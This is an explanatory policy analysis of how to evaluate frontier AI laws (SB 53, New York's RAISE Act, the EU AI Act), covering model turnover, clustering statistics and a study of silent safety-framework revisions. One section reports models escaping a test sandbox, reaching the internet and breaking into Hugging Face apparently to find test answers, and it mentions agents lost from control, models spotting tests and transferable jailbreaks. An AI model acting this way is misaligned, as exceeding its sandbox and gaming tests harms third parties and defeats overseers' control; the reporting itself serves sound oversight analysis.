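# Developer practices rather than model versions as the unit of AI regulatory evaluation

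## Why the unit of evaluation matters when AI models are soon replaced

Frontier AI laws cover the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. The governments that passed these new laws will want to know whether they lead developers to take more care and whether fewer people come to harm. To find out, an evaluator must first pick a *unit of evaluation*, meaning the thing whose condition they record and compare. Most safety tests run on models, so one option is the *model version*, a specific model with its own weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and safeguards. But developers replace a version after a year or so, while a law can take several years to evaluate. For a unit that lasts longer, an evaluator could record what a developer does each time it builds and releases a model, or compare models that share a level of dangerous ability.

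Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's client alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Suppose an evaluator ran safety tests on every model on sale in December 2025, just before the law took effect, repeats them a year later on the models on sale then, and takes another six months to analyze and review the results. When the results come out in mid-2027, few if any models from the first round will still be on sale, and the older ones from the second round will be being phased out. A legislator reading the results will want to know about the models people are using at that point, but the evaluator will have tested hardly any of the newest ones.

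### How fast models come and go

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes enough dates to check how realistic this is. The table combines launch dates from Anthropic's *Release notes* with retirement dates from its *Model deprecations*. For the three oldest models, the launch month comes from the date in the model's identifier.

| Claude model | Launch | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 19, 2026 |
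| Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | June 15, 2026 |
| Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 15, 2025 | None announced |
| Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | January 22, 2027 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | Not before February 2027 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February 17, 2026 | Not before February 2027 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | Not before April 2027 |
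| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | Not before May 2027 |
| Fable 5, Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | Not before June 2027 |
| Sonnet 5 | June 30, 2026 | Not before June 2027 |
| Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | Not before July 2027 |
| Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | Not before September 2027 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | Not before September 2027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 28, 2026 | Not before September 2027 |
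| Haiku 5.5 | October 7, 2026 | Not before October 2027 |

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on the day Newsom signed SB 53 and retired it eleven months after the law took effect. On January 1, 2026, customers could use ten Claude models through Anthropic's own platforms, including a few older ones not in the table. By early December, eight of the ten had been retired, leaving little of the evaluator's first-round sample. Opus 4.5 is due to be retired in January 2027, and Haiku 4.5 has passed the earliest retirement date Anthropic gave for it.

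Over the same eleven months, fifteen new model names appeared, counting Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November but not a preview model. Even that count is debatable, because Anthropic describes Fable 5 as "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are therefore two versions only if a change of safeguards makes a new version, which it does under the definition above. Anthropic also suspended access to both between June 12 and July 1, 2026, so an evaluator who had scheduled testing for those weeks could not have tested either.

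According to Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, the company has deprecated most of its models by around a year after release. OpenAI is somewhat slower. GPT-5 from August 2025 and o3 from April 2025 both shut down on December 11, 2026, after sixteen and twenty months, and one version of GPT-4o from August 2024 lasts until January 2027. A two-year study could just about follow that last model from release to shutdown, but not many others.

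Anthropic concedes that when it retires models, researchers "lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies", but it has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again. A regulator could therefore ask for access to retired models and run the same tests on them and on new ones. This would help with the historical record, but the legislator of mid-2027 would still be asking about different models.

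### What the evaluator is trying to estimate

The aim is to measure the *regime effect*, the difference between what happens under a law or other set of rules and what would have happened without it. This is different from a before-and-after gap, such as the one between two small Claude models. Anthropic (2026) gave each model 61 requests that violate the company's usage policy, such as writing malware, and ran each request ten times. Haiku 4.5, on sale before SB 53 took effect, refused 66.6% of the time. Haiku 5.5, from October 2026, refused 84.3% of the time. The newer model also helped with permitted security work more often (98.9%, up from 88.7%), so it was not simply refusing more of everything.

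The improvement of 17.7 percentage points is real, but it would be a mistake to credit SB 53 for it, even though the law took effect between the two models' releases. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) describes duties to publish and report, which could affect a small model's handling of malware requests only indirectly. Anthropic also had another year of safety research behind the newer model, and it had commercial reasons to improve. Customers who let an AI agent read their email do not want a stranger's hidden instructions to take it over, and on a benchmark for that kind of attack, the chance of the attack succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% to 7.1%. New models also bring new abilities, which an evaluator can mistake for effects of the law. Finally, Haiku 4.5, the baseline, launched two weeks after Newsom signed the bill, so if Anthropic had already begun to adapt,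 the baseline includes some of the law's effect.

If a better design isolates the regime effect on the models of 2025 and 2026, applying that estimate to the models of 2027 is still a separate step. This step is called *transport*, which means applying an effect estimated in one population to another. Transport can fail even when the original estimate is perfect, because it depends on what the two populations have in common.

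The refusal rate raises a different problem. It is a *surrogate*, a measure used in place of the outcome people ultimately care about, which here is the damage malware does, and a surrogate can fail to track that outcome. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models.

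One alternative to the model version is the *developer practice*, something a company does repeatedly across models, such as testing before release, staffing a safety team or reporting incidents. Many companies write down some of their practices in a *safety framework*, a published policy on how they identify, test for and limit severe risks. Another alternative is the *capability tier*, a band of dangerous ability, defined by a developer or regulator, that triggers set safeguards when a model reaches it. Anthropic's CB-1 tier, for example, covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as CB-1 models, though they differ a good deal in general ability.

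Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the best-developed case for focusing on the company, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They expect frontier companies to change far more slowly than their models, and they argue that safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model more than of the model itself. A widely used model that was safe last month may not be safe today if someone has found a new way around its safeguards and the developer was not watching. They compare this with banking, where one failed process can make a sound product dangerous overnight, and contrast it with drugs, where the manufacturer's actions do not usually make the product riskier after it ships. Their paper is about what laws should target, however, and offers no data on whether companies with better processes cause less harm. It therefore gives some reason to measure companies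 but does not show that the measurements would be meaningful.

### The law, the measurement and the harm

Regulating companies and measuring them are separate choices, and the harm may occur somewhere else again. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) illustrates thresholds with a US law that limits lead to 100 parts per million in any accessible part of a product for young children. The law regulates products and the firms that sell them, a laboratory measures the lead in a part, and the harm happens to a child. Regulators can enforce the limit without tracking children's health because doctors have long known what lead does to children.

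Frontier AI regulation also acts on one unit and aims to prevent harm measured in another, but the science connecting the two is not settled. The California law acts on developers, with some duties that arise for each new model, while the harm it is meant to prevent is counted in people and events. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risk in terms of the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. An evaluator cannot use that as the outcome because, with luck, the count will be zero both before and after the law, which would not show whether the law helped. Evaluators therefore need surrogate outcomes, and may be tempted to measure whatever the law happens to name.

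Evaluating only the models that a law covers can miss risks from other models. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a small OpenAI model released in the same month as the veto, would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold, although it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. An evaluator who tested only the covered models would have missed it. If developers had then moved their riskier work into smaller models, the covered models might have looked safer while the overall danger stayed the same.

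Some harms involve no property of any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly and loses it to a foreign government, which builds dangerous models of its own. Tests on the developer's released models would show nothing wrong. They also consider two models that are tolerable separately but dangerous together: a capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a weak model that has it. In such cases the evaluator would need to examine the company, regardless of what the law applies to.

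### Why 96 versions are worth about 16

The large number of model versions mostly does not make up for their short lives, because the versions are *clustered*. Observations from the same source resemble each other, so they provide less information than independent ones. Versions from one developer share training data, staff, safety methods and often much of their code.

The loss is easy to calculate. Take m versions from one developer, give every version's score the same variance σ², and let every pair of scores correlate at ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m². That works out as

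(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the versions were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The term in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would provide the same information.

Twelve developers with eight versions each would give an evaluator 96 versions. Twelve is a realistic figure, since Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. If versions from the same developer correlate at 0.7, then 70% of the variation in scores lies between developers and 30% between versions of the same developer. The design effect is 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.7 = 5.9, so the 96 versions are equivalent to about 96 / 5.9 ≈ 16 independent ones. An evaluator who treats all 96 as independent will report a margin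 of error about 2.4 (the square root of 5.9) times too small.

More releases barely help, because the small number of developers still limits the number of independent observations. If each developer had sixteen versions instead of eight, the 192 versions would still be equivalent to only about 17 independent observations. No number of releases could raise that figure above 12 / 0.7, which is also about 17. For a study confined to the United States, where Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier firms at five to ten, the limit is between 7 and 14.

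The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, and a real study would have to estimate it for each measure. At 0.3, the 96 versions would count as about 31 independent ones. Anthropic's own figures show why a single number is too simple. Four of its models on sale in autumn 2026 refused between 81.0% and 88.5% of the harmful coding requests, a narrow range for models of very different size and price. Haiku 4.5, which is a year older, falls well outside that range. Versions released further apart probably resemble each other less, so the formula probably underestimates slightly how many independent versions a long series of releases is equivalent to.

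It may be too optimistic in another way, because it treats the twelve developers as independent. Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed systems can share vulnerabilities because they have come to process information in similar ways. Bommasani and colleagues cite work in which a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) written for one language model also worked on many others.

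An evaluator can recover some of the lost information by comparing each developer's later versions with its own earlier ones. This is more precise because it cancels out whatever is constant about the developer, whereas the design effect applies in full to averages across developers and to comparisons between developers under the law and developers outside it. But the law starts on the same day for every developer it covers, so the before-and-after difference also includes the effect of any other industry-wide change around that day. And if some developers respond to the law and others ignore it, the estimate of the average response still rests on twelve developers, however many models each one releases.

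### Four tests for a unit of evaluation

A good unit of evaluation would stay the same long enough to be followed, exist in sufficient numbers, be hard to make look better without actually changing it, and correlate with harm. No candidate does well on all four criteria, and doing better on one can mean doing worse on another.

To show a law's effect, the unit of evaluation has to stay the same from before the law starts until it has had time to work. Model versions, almost by definition, don't last that long. Companies more easily do, but a company can keep its name while everything behind it changes. A practice can too, since "we test before release" may describe a month of expert work one year and an afternoon of automated tests the next. The content of the unit has to stay the same, so evaluators need to record it at the start to know later whether it changed.

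Using the firm as the unit of evaluation gives a small sample. Practices seem to provide more observations because one company repeats them for every model, but those repetitions cluster by company, just as model versions do.

Resistance to gaming matters because companies will know how they are being measured. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to have reasons to keep models just below a computing threshold. They think rules triggered by dangerous properties create a worse incentive, since a developer can avoid the trigger by not looking for the property. Models can also distort the measurement, and Bengio and colleagues report that they now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. The problem is most obvious when evaluating practices, because a policy document takes little effort to write. Outside checking is the main defence, and Bommasani and colleagues make external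 verifiability one of their criteria for choosing a threshold. They point to an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them and met with widespread "null compliance".

Tracking harm is the most important test and has the least evidence behind it. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it was too early to assess in detail how new legal requirements, including SB 53, would affect risk management or outcomes, and that missing incident reports made it hard to judge how well existing practices reduce risk. Incident counts are an unreliable measure of harm because reporting is patchy even where it is compulsory, as Bommasani and colleagues note of adverse reactions to vaccines, and a law that makes developers report incidents can raise the count even while harm is falling.

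## What the laws of California, New York and the EU bind

What an evaluator can observe depends heavily on what the law makes companies write down. California, New York and the EU each impose some duties on the developer and others on the individual model. This mixture reflects a disagreement about whom frontier AI rules should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for covering the developer in July 2025, less than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Ball has since joined OpenAI, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice.

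### The argument for covering companies

A regulatory law needs a trigger, a condition that brings someone under it. For SB 1047 the trigger was mainly training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept compute as a proxy for danger, since the law often uses proxies, but they object that this one goes out of date. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, works through a problem before answering, and on many tasks it does better the longer it runs. Some of its ability therefore comes from computing done when a customer asks a question, which a count of training compute leaves out. Small models like o1-mini probably fall below the threshold too, and within months o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. As computing gets cheaper, more and more unremarkable models also cross a fixed threshold, and a regulator short of technical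 staff has to spend time on them.

Training compute is also hard to count. Developers train models partly on text that other models generated, and lawmakers have to specify whether the compute used to generate that text counts. They also have to decide how to count training runs that fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, and models that keep learning after release. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train another model with less compute than the threshold, lawmakers would have to decide whether to cover the second model too. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but in too many ways, and different states could choose different answers.

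If lawmakers named the dangerous properties themselves instead of using a proxy, developers would be tempted not to look for them. The law would also depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and finding out is one of the main proposed aims of regulation.

Even a perfect threshold for models would miss some risks. Besides the stolen algorithmic secret, the paper's hypothetical examples include a developer that vets its staff poorly and suffers sabotage of its safety-critical systems, another that quietly abolishes an internal check against such failures, and a company that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. In the last case, the danger comes partly from the model and partly from the people, strategies and other software around it. A company could also run hundreds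 of small models in parallel, each below any threshold.

Companies change more slowly than models and are easier for legislators without technical training to follow. The paper's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. The paper rejects regulating uses as the main approach, largely because doing so spreads the burden so widely. It argues that under a Texas bill of 2025, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

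They concede that rules about models and uses keep a role, and that many duties on a company will in practice concern its models. A law could also combine a trigger based on models with duties on the whole company, which they call a possible intermediate step. They say their views could be mistaken.

### Objections

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise and answer the objection that a developer could split its research spending among several legal entities so that none reaches the threshold. They reply that the law already has ways to treat related entities as one, such as the common-control tests in banking regulation, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by counting affiliates' revenue, but Brookings reports a worry that companies will arrange their operations to stay below the law's revenue threshold.

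The other objection, which concerns the authors more, is that the rule covers too few companies. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss much of the danger. The authors answer that the leading companies would still need rules of their own, but they admit they have no very good answer on how to regulate everyone else. California's legislators made a similar admission in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

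Bommasani and colleagues, whose report shaped SB 53, were more doubtful about thresholds based on the developer. They considered generic thresholds, such as company size, mostly undesirable. Among measures of cost, they preferred training compute, combined with other metrics. A company's size may not reflect how much frontier AI work it does. A threshold on AI research spending mostly avoids this problem because it measures the relevant activity.

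Of these objections, the spread of dangerous abilities matters most to an evaluator, who could miss harm from developers that are not covered, just as with models that are not covered.

### From whom to regulate to what to measure

Only part of this argument about coverage also supports using the developer as the unit of evaluation, namely that companies change slowly and that there are risks no model test can reveal.

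A legal definition of "new model" will tend either to demand paperwork for trivial changes or to miss important ones, because developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and wrap them in new software. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer report at regular intervals on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and also whenever it makes a major risky decision, whatever it calls that decision. Regular reports would give evaluators a better time series than reports tied to releases, because a change in a company's release habits would not look like a change in its reporting.

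With so few companies, a regulator can concentrate its few experts, but an evaluator has few independent observations. Evaluators in other fields often compare people or firms just above a legal threshold with those just below it, because the two groups should otherwise be similar. The $1 billion spending threshold doesn't supply a good comparison group, because there may be no AI company just below it, and one far below it will differ from OpenAI in almost every respect.

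A trigger also only has to sort companies into covered and not covered. An evaluator can't tell from a company's $1 billion in spending whether it took more care this year than last, and so needs particular practices to record. The paper deliberately leaves open which practices the law should require, but the statutes are more specific.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a hybrid of the kind just described. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which resolves one of the counting problems. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding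 year. SB 53 uses revenue where Ball and Ramakrishnan would use spending, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell would escape the heavier duties.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten subjects, among them capability thresholds, cybersecurity, outside assessment and internal governance. The duty to comply makes the developer's own promises enforceable. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An evaluator can therefore date the material changes and read the developer's reasons for them. But a review that changes nothing may not be made public, and the developer initially decides which changes are material.

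Other duties apply to each model. When a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, it must publish a report with the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can put this information in a system card, the technical document that many already publish at release. Each large developer's framework must also explain how the developer decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. These developers therefore help decide how many model reports there will be, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for instance, could be covered by one report or two.

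Some of the most relevant information stays out of public view. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statute exempts these filings from public-records requests, although from January 1, 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymized incident totals. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years, so a state evaluator with access to it could read the redacted passages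 long after publication.

A before-and-after comparison may underestimate the effect of these duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the state AI bills that became law were the more modest ones, which mirror industry practice, and according to SB 53, the major developers already had frameworks. A duty to continue a practice can still matter if companies would otherwise have stopped, but the comparison would show no change.

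### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law is close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026. The law will take effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original bill applied to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version adopts California's division between frontier and large frontier developers. It requires safety plans, transparency reports and incident disclosures, but legislators dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections found in earlier drafts.

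Two differences between New York's law and California's still matter to an evaluator. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services. According to Davis Polk, the office will administer the law, enforce parts of it and approve federal rules as alternative standards for incident reporting. The office can also make its own rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California's legislators removed a similar power for the Attorney General from the bill and instead had the Department of Technology make recommendations. New York's office might use its power to make companies' reports easier to compare, but it could also change developers' duties in the middle of a study. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating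 Frontier AI Models* puts New York's penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The one-year gap between California's law and New York's provides only a weak natural experiment. New York would be the untreated case in 2026, but the same developers already follow California's law, and Brookings considers them unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. Illinois, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list with New York among the states that SB 53 has inspired, will probably add little evidence for the same reason. At most, an evaluator could check whether incident reports start to arrive faster.

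### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act ties a company's duties to individual models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the company that provides such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

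The EU addresses the company as a whole through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter write a framework for the whole company, assess at least once a year whether it is adequate and whether they are following it, and log how and why they change it. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release, which takes less work if the model closely resembles one already accepted as safe. For their most capable models, they normally update the report at least every six months. These updates give an evaluator several assessments of the same model over time, which California's release reports do not.

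The EU and California also count models differently. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as a single model. In California, a substantially modified version needs its own report. The same family of releases could therefore count as one model in the EU and four in California, so an evaluator who pooled the two sets of reports would have to choose one definition and recode the reports that use the other.

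The laws also differ in who can see companies' documents. In California the documents are public but may have gaps. In the EU, the AI Office receives fuller versions, and companies publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders will therefore find California's law easier to study than the EU's, which the Commission is better placed to study.

The EU duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The year without fines may not separate the effect of a duty from the effect of a penalty, because companies knew the fines were coming and had reason to prepare early.

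The table sorts the main duties by the unit they bind.

| Law | Duty | Unit | Observable trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Developer | Public document, possibly with redactions |
| SB 53 | Review it yearly and justify material changes within 30 days | Developer | New version with reasons; perhaps nothing if unchanged |
| SB 53 | Define thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Capability tier, if the developer uses tiers | Thresholds in the framework |
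| SB 53 | Report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Model version | Public report or system card |
| SB 53 | Summarize assessments of risk from internal use | Developer | Confidential filing, usually every three months |
| SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Incident | Confidential filing; yearly totals from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Developer | Public document from 2027 |
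| RAISE Act | Publish transparency reports | Model version | Public report from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Incident | Filing with the state from 2027 |
| EU Code | Keep a framework and assess it yearly | Developer | Copy and change log at the AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| EU Code | Report on each model before release | Model, as the EU defines it | Report at the AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
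| EU Act and Code | Report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Incident | Filing with the AI Office |

### What the reporting duties missed in 2026

The duties closest to actual harm leave the least public evidence, and an incident in July 2026 showed how much they can miss. OpenAI was testing several of its models' ability to hack, with their safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that the models found an unknown flaw in the only service linking their isolated test environment to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the test answers. At least one of the models was unreleased, so it had no public model report under SB 53. This is close to the case Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind when they wrote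 about internal use.

According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the incident under SB 53, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes this kind of safety evaluation. The statute is slightly broader than that, because a critical safety incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception is for evaluations designed to elicit that deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Lawyers could argue about whether the models deceived OpenAI in the relevant sense. Since the definition leaves even this prominent case in doubt, an evaluator cannot use it to count incidents reliably.

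The number of missing cases may be large. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Possibly none of those incidents met SB 53's definition. Comparing companies by the incidents they disclose would be no better. When KQED reported on the case, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed any containment failures, so the two most forthcoming companies would have ranked worst.

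The lawsuit followed a formal investigation, during which the California Attorney General announced a subpoena to OpenAI in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The complaint's first page cites California's older unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. If OpenAI now tightens its testing, an evaluator will struggle to separate the effect of SB 53 from that of these general laws, which would have applied anyway.

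SB 53 had produced a dispute by February. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's own framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The advocacy group ARI had predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. That fits the events of 2026 fairly well, since a watchdog raised the first case and the victim detected the intrusion in the second. Enforcement of this kind will expose violations more often at companies that attract attention, so the number of alleged violations is a poor measure of each company's compliance.

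### Federal preemption

Congress could still override the state laws, but it had not done so by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the attempts so far, none of which is a statute. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. The White House proposed a light national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules can displace laws like Colorado's AI Act. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the suits against it. A state can therefore change a law in the middle of an evaluation even if neither a court nor Congress forces it to.

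The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, bears on the duties in the table. The two had proposed a three-year preemption of state laws in a June draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. In her November 19 summary, Trahan instead calls for a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place. Under the stricter wording, the effect on SB 53 would depend largely on whether courts counted its existing duties as new. If they did, and Congress did not replace those duties with comparable ones, California's record of frameworks and model reports could end after a year or two, before most evaluations of the law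 had finished.

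## Published safety frameworks before and after California's law

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other developers had followed by February 2025. An evaluator can compare frameworks from before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, with frameworks from after it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) makes such a comparison while studying the narrower question of how much readers can learn about changes to a framework from the developer's own description of them. SB 53 is relevant to that question because it requires large developers to justify material changes, but Zhu did not design the study to evaluate the law.

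### How Zhu compared the documents

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, gathered 43 framework files from the twelve developers. Nine are re-uploads, meaning that the developer replaced a file without changing its version number. Most re-uploads only fixed small errors. But in March 2025, Meta used one to narrow the scope of its whole framework, which no longer covered models that only match the existing frontier. Evaluators who want to know what a company promised on a given date need saved copies, because different texts may share a version number.

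Seven of the developers have published more than one numbered or dated version of their safety frameworks, for a total of nineteen revisions. Zhu traced twelve of these revisions in detail, looking for each commitment in the next version and recording any new ones. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly, which gave 710 commitments to code.

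A change counts as *material* if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who carries it out
- how strongly it binds
- what the developer discloses
- what has to happen after a given result

Changing "will" to "may" is material, but rewording at the same strength is not. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", but not if it begins with "for example", because the items then only illustrate a rule.

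Zhu then checked each material change against the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement post. Meta used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, but its 2026 framework allows release if mitigations bring the risk down. Meta disclosed this in its changelog, so Zhu coded the change as *announced*. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog lists "adjusting the update cadence" but not the direction of the change, so Zhu coded it as *partially announced*. OpenAI once promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. Its framework now has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog includes the removal of the promise, so Zhu coded the change as *silent*.

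The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic made 79 material changes to its safety framework between version 1.0 and version 2.0, released in October 2024. It announced 35 of them, partially announced 32 and did not announce 12. The strict rate of silent changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 56% (44 of 79). The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 15% (12 of 79).

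### What changed and what developers disclosed

Developers gave some account of the changes in eight of the twelve traced revisions. In those eight, 252 of 392 material changes were silent on the strict reading (64%) and 118 on the lenient reading (30%). About a third of the changes were silent only on the strict reading, because the developer pointed to roughly the right part of the document without identifying the change. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

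Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its framework, but on the strict reading this text did not disclose 58 of the 86 material changes. Redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every edit, disclose changes more completely. Anthropic published them for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the accompanying written summaries omitted two.

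Zhu's study found that 75% of changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. Zhu counts a change that strengthens a commitment in some ways and weakens it in others as a weakening, but excluding those cases only lowers the share to 70%. Including the 173 new commitments that developers added has a larger effect, lowering the share to 48% of all material changes. New commitments do not necessarily make up for lost ones, but the 75% figure alone makes the frameworks look as if they shrank more than they did.

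Developers were also less open about weakenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings counted as silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. This difference is only suggestive, because the significance test (p = 0.022) ignores clustering within each document and the gap nearly vanishes on the lenient reading, at 33% against 30%. Developers omitted weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but described weakenings more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the people who write changelogs may be most interested in what they have added.

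No second person has checked the coding behind these findings. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules, settled the doubtful cases. The reliability checks also used Claude models. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, and their agreement with Zhu on whether changes were announced, partially announced or silent was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Models from one family may well share mistakes, and Anthropic, which makes them, is one of the developers whose documents they coded.

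The strict rate seems fairly robust to this. On the sample, it was 52% and 55% using the two models' codes, and 58% using Zhu's. The lenient rate is much less reliable, because it fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases.
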